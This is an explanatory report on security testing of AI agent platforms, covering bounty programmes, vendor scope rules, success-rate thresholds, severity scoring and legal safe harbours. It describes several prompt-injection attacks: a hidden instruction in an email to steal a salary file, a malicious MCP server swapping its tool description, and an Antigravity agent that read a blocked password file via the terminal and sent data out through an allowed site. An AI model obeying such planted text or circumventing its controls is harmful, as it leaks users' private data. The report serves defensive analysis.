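# Who should test the security of AI agent platforms: public bug bounties, restricted programmes and shared red teaming

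## Agent platforms and the ordinary ways of finding security flaws

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by operating other software, for example to search a mailbox, edit files, book travel, or write and run code. An agent platform is the model together with the software, tools, connectors and add-on marketplace that let it act. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers and act with their users' permissions, so a flaw in a platform can leak private data or trigger actions the user never wanted. Vendors rely on their own staff and, to some degree, on outsiders to find these flaws. People in the field disagree about whether outside testing should be open to anyone who accepts published rules or limited to selected testers.

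### What an agent platform consists of

The model interprets text and picks the next step. Only its developer can retrain it, unless the developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If attackers can trick the model, a customer can change models or wait for a better version.

The program that runs around an agent's model is called the harness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes it as the layer that manages prompts, memory and access to tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that it operates as a loop in which the model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. The harness may come from the model's developer, another company or an open-source project,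 and whoever maintains the code can fix it with an ordinary software update.

Permissions determine which of the model's proposed actions go ahead. In Anthropic's apps, the user can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. For example, an agent may be free to read a calendar but have to ask before it sends an invitation. The vendor decides which settings exist and what the defaults are, and the user or an administrator at the user's employer chooses among them. Users who face dozens of approval prompts sometimes stop paying attention to them, which weakens the protection. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and its coding agent can now present a whole plan for approval at the start.

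Tools are services a model can call, such as email or a database, and a connector is the software that links a tool to the agent. The usual standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and later gave to a Linux Foundation body. In MCP, the host is the application the user interacts with. It starts a separate client for each server, which is the program that offers the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent, while each server should receive only the context it needs and no information about the other servers.

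The protocol's design cannot guarantee that developers will implement it securely. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it. In one demonstration that the NSA cites, researchers attached a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp connector. The server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then swapped it after its second use. Because the model reads tool descriptions as trusted context, the server could use them to steer the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. A server's developer can fix its code, and the maker of the host can isolate the server or refuse it. Changes to the protocol, such as the stricter authorisation rules of July 2026, come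 from its maintainers and help only once implementers adopt them.

Users find many of these add-ons in a marketplace or directory. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in the company's own directory. Other directories carry skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. A directory's operator can review an add-on, demand changes or delist it, but the developer still runs it. Anthropic tests the connectors it labels "Verified" for quality and compatibility, but warns users that the label is not a security audit and that the tools can change after review. The official MCP Registry, a public index of servers, has looser rules. Under its *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. They check that a publisher owns the name it publishes under,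 but rely on others to scan the code. A connector with an accidental but dangerous coding mistake would presumably stay listed.

Security also depends on how the customer sets up the agent: which accounts it can reach, what machine it runs on and how much it may do without asking. An administrator can now authorise a connector once for an entire organisation, which is convenient but means that one careless choice can affect the whole organisation. Only the customer can correct this set-up, and an outsider who probes the vendor's product from a test account will normally never see it.

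### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail. A stranger has sent one of the messages and hidden an instruction below its visible text, in white letters on a white background. The instruction is to find the salary spreadsheet in the company drive and send it to an outside address.

Such attacks have worked on real products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It told the assistant that it had "full authorization" to retrieve an employee's details and instructed it to submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked for deep research on the day's messages. The email contained no command as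 crude as "ignore previous instructions", and OpenAI says that filters for malicious input do not usually catch such attacks.

In the spreadsheet case, the mail connector fetches the stranger's message, as it should. The harness puts the text into the same stream as the user's request. The model treats the hidden sentence as part of its task and issues requests to search the drive and then send a message with an attachment. If the user has set both actions to run without approval, the permission check passes. The connector then sends the file from the user's account, and the mail server handles it like any other message from the user.

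Almost everyone involved could have prevented this. The model's developer could train the model to give less weight to instructions found in documents. The harness could pause before sending information to a third party and show the user what would be sent, which is roughly what OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism does for links. The connector's developer could offer reading and sending as separate permissions. The customer could leave the drive unconnected or limit outgoing mail to approved recipients. The Frontier Model Forum explains these options using what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The theft requires all three, so removing any one prevents it but makes the agent somewhat less useful. Only the directory's operator could have done little, since the connector worked as advertised.

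These repairs differ in how complete they can be. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C points out that programmers can eliminate the older flaw because a database can handle a query and its data separately. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training it to favour some passages over others makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

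Controls outside the model can give firmer guarantees. A design named CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from while the program runs. If the request is to summarise mail, the program has no step for sending files, and a sentence in a stranger's email cannot add one. The Frontier Model Forum says CaMeL offers deterministic protection but cautions that fixed controls alone may reduce usefulness too much. Vendors can often patch a reported flaw in permissions or a connector, whereas a report about the model may lead only to a lower success rate for the attack. Vendors and researchers dispute whether reports about the model describe security flaws at all.

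The spreadsheet theft is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker only plants text for the assistant to read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions in, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules and approve a refund. In a jailbreak, the user also types the instructions in, but the aim is to get content that the model's developer forbids. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, gives the example of a model that complies with an encoded request for instructions on making a weapon. The report places that failure in the model itself and treats it as a statistical question of how often the model complies and which disguises work. A jailbreak needs no tools or private data. People use these terms loosely, and direct injections overlap with jailbreaks, but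 in the spreadsheet theft, unlike in a jailbreak, the victim is the user, who only asked for a summary.

### Five ways of organising a search for flaws

Software companies had established ways of looking for security flaws long before AI agents existed. The names for these methods overlap in practice, and a company may use several at once.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who sets the scope | Who receives the result |
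|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Nobody; anyone may report | The vendor, in a published policy | The vendor, and often the public later |
| Bug bounty | The testers themselves if it is open; the vendor if it is by invitation | The vendor, with a list of rewards | The vendor, often through a company that runs the bounty |
| Penetration test | The client, who hires a firm | Client and firm, by contract | The client, usually in confidence |
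| Red-team exercise | The organisation that runs it, from staff or outsiders | That organisation, often as a goal to reach | Its security and product teams |
| Audit | The client, sometimes from a list that a regulator or customer accepts | A standard or set of criteria | The client and whoever asked for assurance |

A disclosure programme promises a response but no money, so the company would hear about the spreadsheet trick only if someone stumbled on it or went looking out of interest. A bounty pays people to go looking, if its list of rewards covers the trick. Penetration testers might spend two weeks on the mail connector and login system named in the contract, and never send the assistant a deceptive email because nobody asked them to. A red team would start from the goal of getting a private file out and try whatever route seemed likely to work. An auditor would check whether the company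 requires approval for outgoing mail, whether it keeps logs and whether staff follow the written procedure, but would probably not attack anything.

### From discovery to publication

Someone outside the vendor who finds a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing later at an agreed time. ISO/IEC 29147 is an international standard for the vendor's side of this process.

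A careful researcher first checks whether the vendor offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or block people who test in good faith under its rules. If the spreadsheet trick then works between two test accounts, the researcher records the exact email, the product version, the permission settings and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because the same email may succeed on one try and fail on the next. The researcher then sends a private report through the address or form that the vendor has published.

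The next step is triage. Someone at the vendor tries to reproduce the attack, checks whether anyone has already reported it, judges how serious it is and sends it to the team that can fix it. With an agent platform, that team may work for another company that wrote the connector. Triage can also go wrong. In 2013 a Palestinian student told Facebook about a flaw that let anyone post on another person's page, but the company's engineers misunderstood the report. The student then used the flaw to post on Mark Zuckerberg's page, and Facebook refused to pay a bounty because of that post.

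If triage confirms the flaw, the vendor prepares a fix and agrees on a disclosure date with the researcher. The vendor then releases the fix with an advisory, and the researcher publishes an account of the attack. Researchers who get no answer sometimes publish anyway, and that possibility is much of the reason vendors act on reports.

During this process, an authorised body may assign a flaw a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to it by the same name. For example, CVE-2025-49596 refers to a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool developers use to test MCP servers. The flaw let an attacker run code remotely by sending crafted messages. The NSA notes that version 0.14.1 fixed it. With the identifier and the version number, a company can search its machines for older copies and replace them.

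Software can also do that search. The scanner that Yang and colleagues describe has more than 1,400 vulnerability rules for over 75 AI components, and it usually compares the version it finds with the versions known to be vulnerable. They warn that AI projects often number their releases irregularly (one popular program for running models uses build labels such as "b7824"), which breaks tools that expect ordinary version numbers. The deceptive email fits this system even less well, because if the vendor fixes the problem by retraining the model or adding a filter on its own servers, customers have no old copy to look for.

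### Why software firms came to invite outsiders

Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, date back to at least 1983, when the company Hunter & Ready advertised a Volkswagen Beetle as the prize for finding a bug in its operating system. In 1995 Netscape began paying for flaws in a test version of its browser. The practice spread mainly because outsiders were finding flaws anyway. Many who reported one for free received a legal threat. Finders could instead stay silent, publish the flaw, or sell it to brokers, spyware makers and governments, who have paid more than $1 million for some flaws. A bounty lets the finder sell the flaw lawfully to a company that intends to fix it.

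Bug bounties can also be cheap. Microsoft's first bounty programme, which the security researcher Katie Moussouris created, paid a little over $253,000 for 18 vulnerabilities during her time there, or about $14,000 each. Some studies have found that bounties cost much less per flaw than hiring engineers to search. In 2016 the US Defense Department followed with "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bounty. But open programmes also drew many invalid reports, all of which someone had to read. One estimate put the share at 50 to 70 per cent on HackerOne, the largest company running bounties for others. Some firms responded by inviting only researchers they already trusted.

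Agent platforms have inherited both open and invitation-only programmes from ordinary software security. Supporters of open programmes argue that a vendor cannot know in advance who will think of the attack that works, and that criminals will look for flaws without being invited. Prompt injection depends more on persuasive writing than on specialist equipment, so an unusually wide range of people might find a flaw. Published rules also make it possible for researchers the vendor does not know or like to have their reports considered.

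Supporters of gated programmes reply that agents act in live mailboxes and on other companies' services, where a clumsy test can do damage. They also want few people to know about working attacks, which stay dangerous for a long time because injection often has no complete fix. Vendors can give a small group of known testers things they would not give strangers, such as source code, unreleased models or a version with the safeguards switched off, and they spend less time sorting out bad reports.

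## What counts as a security flaw in an agent

Whether a programme is open or gated, the vendor has to tell testers which findings it will accept. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft argued that any bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug. For ordinary software, the definition is fairly settled. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone bypass a restriction the system should enforce, for example to read another customer's files. An engineer can usually find the faulty code and show that a patch fixes it. Many of the most important attacks on agents do not fit this definition well.

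### Where the ordinary definition strains

One difficulty is that a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google staff cannot reproduce an attack, they do not know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. Closely related models also react differently, and a problem may disappear and come back as Google changes a model's tuning. Even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough.

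The flaw may also lie in the model's judgement. In the spreadsheet theft described earlier, the software around the model worked as designed, so an engineer has no faulty line of code to correct. In 2023, OpenAI gave this as a reason to keep such problems out of its bounty. It said model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

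An attacker who hijacks an agent uses power that the user gave it on purpose, whereas exploiting an ordinary vulnerability usually gives the attacker power that nobody granted. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority.

### Security, safety and intended behaviour

Vendors therefore sort reports into categories, which often determine whether anyone pays for the report or fixes the problem. A login error that lets a stranger read a user's mailbox is a security vulnerability, because an attacker can cross a boundary the system should enforce. An assistant that misunderstands "tidy my inbox" and deletes a year of mail has a safety flaw, because it has done harm without an attacker being involved. If the assistant sends a message without asking because the user switched approvals off, the vendor will probably call the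 behaviour intended.

An indirect prompt injection has an attacker and a victim, like a security vulnerability, but it works through the model's judgement, like many safety flaws. Vendors classify it differently. Microsoft lists prompt injection among its AI security vulnerabilities and can rate it "Critical". OpenAI (2026) put it first among the agent risks in its Safety Bug Bounty, a public programme for harmful problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety and security teams both check reports and can pass them between their programmes, so choosing the wrong programme should do a researcher little harm.

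Researchers have a harder time when a vendor says the behaviour they reported is intended. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in agent. One researcher reported that hidden instructions could make it leak data, and said Google had flagged the report as "intended behavior". Willison (2025) quotes that account in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, but also notes that Google's page listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix. Another researcher's post, *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), describes a reply in which Google treated an injection as expected behaviour or a known issue, and as out of scope.

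Those labels should mean different things, because customers can expect a vendor to leave intended behaviour alone but eventually to repair a known issue. Some of these problems were also older than Antigravity. Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, describes several weaknesses that had been known since at least May 2025 in Windsurf, the product on which Google based Antigravity.

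### What the vendors' rules accept

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Anthropic published the current version of its public bounty policy in May 2026. Google has had a separate reward programme for AI products since October 2025. Microsoft's Copilot Bounty Program, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer versions of its assistant.

| Vendor | A stranger's text hijacks the agent | Proof required | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
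|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if it causes a harmful action or leaks sensitive data | Must work at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks excluded |
| Anthropic | Not named; the programme covers infrastructure and code | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | Excluded; separate email address |
| Google | Accepted if, for example, it changes a victim's account | Reporter must verify the issue and show a clear threat | Excluded; feedback button in the product |
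| Microsoft | Accepted if it has a security impact on someone other than the attacker | Must be reproducible on the latest version | Excluded from the bounty; separate reporting option |

OpenAI's 50% clause applies only to injections by third parties. The company also accepts reports that its agents perform disallowed actions on its own website at scale, or take any other potentially harmful action if the harm is plausible and material, and it sets no percentage for either. Problems outside the listed categories may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

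Anthropic's scope is narrower. Its policy excludes "model content and responses" and does not name prompt injection, so a researcher who hijacks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, would presumably have to show that the attack bypassed a software control, such as the permission prompt that appears before the agent runs a command. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around that prompt.

Google's AI bug bounty probably excludes prompt injections only if they affect just what the model writes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were all out of scope, but heise's *Google* reported that qualifying bugs include injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. This reading reconciles the two reports and fits Google's description of the excluded problems as content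 issues. Google's highest category, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, covers attacks that alter a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that Google wants people to report content issues through the product because the feedback button records details, such as the model version, that its safety teams need.

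Microsoft also excludes attempts to extract the system prompt (the standing instructions a vendor gives its model) and cases in which the model only appears to run code. Mindgard, a security company, disagrees about system prompts because, in its experience, they can reveal how a product works and hint at what its tools may do. A leaked prompt may well help an attacker plan, but if the leak is enough to defeat a control, the control was already weak and is the better thing to report.

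All four vendors exclude jailbreaks from these bounties, though some pay for them in private programmes. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons: a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, staff struggle to tell new ones from duplicates, and there may be infinitely many of them. Attackers can also reword indirect injections endlessly. Only the first reason clearly distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect injections, so the case for treating them differently has to be based on who is harmed.

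Vendors also exclude problems they are already working on. Microsoft may decline to pay for any category of flaw where it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Anthropic warns that it will probably close many reports about Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates while it works on a general fix. This is reasonable for a flaw with one cause and a scheduled fix, since the vendor would otherwise pay repeatedly for the same information. An investigation into prompt injection could go on for years, and researchers would have little reason to report new variants in the meantime.

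### An injection that works once in fifty tries

Of these rules, only OpenAI's sets a numerical threshold. The restructuring email that OpenAI described worked in half of its tests, so it would only just meet that threshold. An injection that works once in fifty tries would fall well short.

Suppose an attacker sends that 2% injection to 500 people whose assistants read it, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The expected number of hijacks is 500 × 0.02 = 10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^500, or about 99.996%. With 35 recipients, at least one hijack is already more likely than not. An attack that works half the time but can reach only ten people produces five hijacks on average, yet that one meets OpenAI's threshold.

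The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose instead that the injection works only with a particular setting, and that all 500 people work for the same company, which has a 2% chance of using that setting. The expected number of hijacks is still ten, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 500. A tester who tries the attack fifty times on one account cannot tell how its success varies between customers.

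tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on an engineering blog, makes a similar argument about scale. It imagines an agent that handles a million tool calls a day and an injection that works 8% of the time, and arrives at 80,000 unauthorised transfers. This number is far too high, because it assumes that every call meets the attacker's text and can move money. But the post is right that a yes-or-no test of reproducibility leaves out the number of attempts an attacker can make.

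Vendors have good reasons to want reliable attacks. According to OpenAI, as reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate a bug, see when someone can exploit it and understand its impact. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before October 2025, some manipulated inputs qualified only if an adversary could "reliably" trigger an error in a security control.

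A high success rate also makes a repair easier to verify. If an attack that used to work half the time fails five times in a row after a repair, an engineer can be fairly confident that something has changed, since an unrepaired system would produce that result only about 3% of the time. If the attack used to work 2% of the time, it would have to fail 149 times in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

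This does not seem like enough to justify the cut-off. A script can run 149 trials unattended, and engineers may not need the model to misbehave at all. If the repair is a new approval step before outgoing mail, they can replay the recorded request to send the file and check that the harness stops it. If the repair is retraining, they do have to measure a rate. But if retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 2%, the attack no longer meets the rule, even though emailing it to 500 people would still be expected to cause ten thefts.

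A better argument for the threshold is that it lets staff reject false reports quickly. If a researcher claims that an attack works half the time, ten failures in a row are strong evidence against the claim, because they would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. If the claimed rate is 2%, ten failures in a row would occur 82% of the time. A programme that receives many bad reports could waste a lot of time checking claims with such low rates. Still, the threshold need not be 50%, and the announcement does not fix the number of attempts. An attack with a true rate of 50% would achieve at least five successes in ten tries only about 62% of the time.

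The tianpan.co post suggests asking for better records instead: the exact input, the model version and settings, the number of successes over roughly 20 or more attempts, and a log of at least one complete success. Twenty attempts would be too few for the 2% injection, since two thirds of researchers would never see it work in that many tries. Vendors could ask for more attempts when the claimed success rate is low, and could rely more on their own logs. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers for the conversation identifier, which presumably lets its staff examine a successful attack even if they cannot repeat it.

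The rules at Microsoft, Anthropic and Google set no minimum success rate for an attack, but each company expects a report that its staff can reproduce or that the reporter has verified. Whether they accept a prompt injection that works 2% of the time may therefore depend on how many times someone is willing to try it.

### Actions the user approved in advance

Suppose a programmer has told a coding agent to apply its edits without asking, and a hidden instruction leads the agent to change a file that another program later runs. Anthropic's policy covers almost exactly this case. In "auto-accept-edits" mode, Claude Code can modify every file in its working folder, and other software may execute some of them. Anthropic assigns the risk to the user who enabled the mode and does not consider this a vulnerability. Microsoft likewise excludes vulnerabilities based on user configuration, with "extensive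 or unlikely user actions" as one example.

Google's rule for Antigravity depends on whether the user has turned off automatic execution. A researcher's write-up, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026), quotes Google's page of known issues as inviting reports of command execution when the user has done so. The write-up describes how an agent could edit a trusted project's settings without a prompt and so run code anyway. Anthropic leaves similar behaviour to the user, but here the user has asked the tool not to run commands on its own.

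Following the user's choice is sensible if the user made one. Rehberger found that Antigravity's default let the model decide which commands were safe to run, so users who never opened the settings accepted that risk unknowingly. Anthropic has a stronger case because Claude Code's users have to switch the mode on. But many users probably would not realise that giving an agent permission to edit files can also let it run programs.

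A more workable test than prior approval is whether the user would have recognised the harmful action as part of what they approved. Someone who lets an assistant send meeting replies, for example, has not agreed to let strangers collect salary records. Applied strictly, the argument from prior approval would exclude nearly every hijack, because agents almost always use permissions that someone granted. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft evidently do not apply it that strictly.

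The model may refuse a harmful command even when the user has approved nothing. Rehberger needed some effort to get past such refusals in Antigravity, but regards them as suggestions, not a security boundary. A vendor could argue from the same premise that getting past a refusal is not a vulnerability, since there was no boundary to cross. Rehberger instead concludes that the product relies too much on the model and needs a boundary. That conclusion seems more useful to the person whose computer is at risk.

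### Malicious connectors and harmful combinations

A malicious third-party connector is hard to classify as a security flaw because it may contain no mistake. The server in the WhatsApp demonstration worked as its developer intended when it changed its tool description after the user had accepted it. If there is a flaw, it is in the host that allowed the new description.

OpenAI would apparently accept this attack if the server's text reliably hijacks the agent, but it requires anyone testing MCP risks to follow third parties' terms of service. Researchers can avoid this restriction by building a malicious server and connecting it to their own test account. But they may not be free to test a connector that another company runs, which is where an accidental flaw would be.

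Microsoft's consumer Copilot rules cover third-party and open-source components of the service, but not third-party vulnerabilities that have no qualifying effect on Copilot. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that the company has expanded its bounties more widely to third-party code. But for a hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities in agents that users had built insecurely, and flaws that it could address by changing only the documentation. Anthropic may pay $100 when it coordinates a third party's repair, and promises not to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

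These rules make sense for a connector with an ordinary coding error, because its developer can fix it, but they do less about a malicious connector, whose developer doesn't want to fix it. Rehberger found that Antigravity had no approval step for tools supplied through MCP, and treated this as a weakness in Antigravity regardless of who wrote the tool. That seems right, because an approval step in the host helps against every malicious connector, including undiscovered ones.

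Harm can also come from combining features that a programmer might want separately, such as reading files, running commands and opening web pages. In the Antigravity attack that Willison describes, the security firm PromptArmor hid tiny text in a web page to make the agent collect passwords and code and send them out through its browser. The ordinary file tools blocked access to the password file, so the agent read it with a terminal command. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one where anyone can record incoming requests.

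Microsoft's severity rules for Windows partly address such combinations. If a vulnerability combines with by-design behaviour to produce a more serious kind of attack, Microsoft rates it at the more serious level. But this requires at least one vulnerability. A later Antigravity flaw would meet that condition. According to *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in "Antigravity"*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government security site, the attack combined permitted file creation with a search tool that did not check its input properly to defeat the product's "Strict Mode". Google has patched the flaw.

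When no single part is faulty, the rules have to be based on the outcome. OpenAI's clause on plausible and material harm allows this, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's programme covers design issues that could lead to such harm. In its AI classification, Microsoft also judges an injection by its result. The vendor then has to decide which feature to restrict. Blocking unknown websites or keeping passwords from the agent would stop the attack, but either would make the tool less convenient for users who are not under attack.

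### How severity scores treat chance

Once a vendor accepts a flaw, it has to decide how urgently to fix it. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on how an attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what access it needs, whether a user has to do something, whether the damage spreads to other components, and how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

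CVSS can measure how serious an agent hijack is when it works. CVE-2025-32711, a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the victim, scored 9.3, according to the tianpan.co post. But the base score does not include a success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is rated high if the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and low otherwise. Suppose an attack over the internet needs no account or click, spreads beyond the vulnerable component, exposes highly confidential data and allows minor tampering. It scores 9.3 if its complexity is low and 7.5 if it is high. Two injections that work 2% and 40% of the time could therefore both score 7.5, or both score 9.3 if the assessor does not count the model's randomness as complexity.

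Ordinary software also has flaws that depend on chance. In a race condition, for example, an attack works only if two operations happen in the right order. CVSS largely ignores these odds too, which is defensible because attackers can often keep trying until they succeed. The same argument applies to an injection that an attacker can email to thousands of people. The argument is weaker if a failed attempt would alert the victim, or if the attacker has only one chance.

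Microsoft's AI classification has a similar limit. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is "Critical" if it requires no interaction and "Important" if the victim must click at least once. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but gives no scale for success rates. For attacks that infer facts about a model's training data, it does require that the attacker be able to reach a "sufficient" level of confidence or accuracy, but it doesn't say how much is sufficient.

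OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed a separate system, AIVSS, because CVSS was designed for code, not agent behaviour. The tianpan.co post recommends written examples for each severity level, with theft of another customer's data and unauthorised destructive actions at the top and a rude reply at the bottom. It also recommends that vendors pay more for attacks that succeed more often. Success rate is only part of the risk, since the email attack that works 2% of the time becomes dangerous when many people receive it. An outside tester can measure how often an attack works on a test account, but usually only the vendor can estimate how many agents would read the attacker's text and what those agents have permission to do.

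## Legal permission to test

Testers can break a law or a contract even when they find a flaw that the vendor wants to hear about. Published programme rules remove most of that risk for testers who follow them. The risk remains for tests that fall outside a programme's scope, that the vendor later decides broke its rules, or that reach other companies' systems.

### What an uninvited tester risks

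The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, allows companies to sue, and prosecutors to charge, people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Doing so wilfully for private financial gain can be a crime.

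Terms of service place contractual limits on researchers in addition to these laws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. If a researcher breaks the terms, the company can sue or, far more easily, close the researcher's account.

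Account closure seems to be the most common of these outcomes. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist without warning or explanation while the artist was documenting what they called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company has also blocked the researcher's credit card and email address. The legal threats the paper cites mostly concern older websites and software. Its closest AI example is OpenAI's argument, in defending a copyright suit, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT by probing it.

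### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people for legitimate research, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for it, or at least to restore them afterwards. The Midjourney artist had not been sued and needed the technical kind. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both voluntarily.

They observed that AI companies control access more tightly than search engines or social networks do. Researchers need an account to use the leading models, and nobody else can see the answers a user receives. Outsiders had still found flaws after release that company staff had missed, for example by writing prompts in languages with little training data. They also argued that policymakers need evidence from people the companies did not select. They therefore wanted protection for research into any behaviour that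 a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. The vendors' bounties cover a much narrower range.

Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any conflicting terms of service for that limited purpose. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. Under the technical part, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer independent and timely review of access requests, and run a transparent appeals process. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

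In return, researchers would have to test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not be allowed to disrupt services or destroy data. Anyone who came across another person's data would have to stop, report it and delete every copy.

One worry is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper answers this well for lawsuits, because protection would depend on what the person did, which a court could examine afterwards. Suspensions are harder, because a company that sees someone extracting dangerous material has to decide quickly whether to stop them. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, with each body responsible for misuse of its keys. This would be a restricted programme, but the vendor would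 not control who gets in. If companies refused to share that control, they could at least let researchers appeal against a suspension under published criteria.

Several companies already ran access programmes for researchers, which the authors called "an inadequate substitute" for independent access. They complained that places were limited, funding was too low and personal connections seemed to help applicants. Some applicants never heard that they had been rejected. Much of this evidence came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and they acknowledged that it left out people whom the risks had already deterred. The evidence shows that these problems occurred, but not how common they were.

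### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although a later version of the proposal described the scope as still somewhat unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

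The main development since then is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that the bounty company HackerOne launched on 20 January 2026 for its customers to adopt. HackerOne (2026) announced that adopters would treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers against related claims by third parties. The statement covers research into behaviour specific to AI systems, such as safety bypasses and unintended outputs. A separate HackerOne statement covers conventional security flaws, and customers can adopt either one alone. The AI statement is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The exemption from terms of service might help a researcher contest a suspension, but the announcement does not commit adopters to keeping accounts open.

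It is unclear whether any leading AI vendor has adopted HackerOne's framework for good faith AI research. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty policy, the fields for both of HackerOne's safe harbours are empty, possibly only because nobody filled them in. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment for CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

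Adoption across other industries may also be slow. HackerOne introduced its statement for conventional flaws, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, in 2022. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, counted it in 171 of 590 programmes, or 29%. The data are private, so nobody else can easily check the count. HackerOne now switches the older statement on by default for new programmes, but customers have to choose the AI version, which probably makes it rarer.

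A programme may allow testing but not as much as a tester needs. Measuring an injection that rarely works, for example, usually requires a script. pwnkit classified 131 of the 590 programmes as banning automated tools and found only two that explicitly allowed them, though these numbers are rough because it sorted the policies by keyword search. Anthropic does not ban scripts outright but forbids tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", and a tester could reasonably be unsure where that limit lies.

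### Anthropic's "sole determination"

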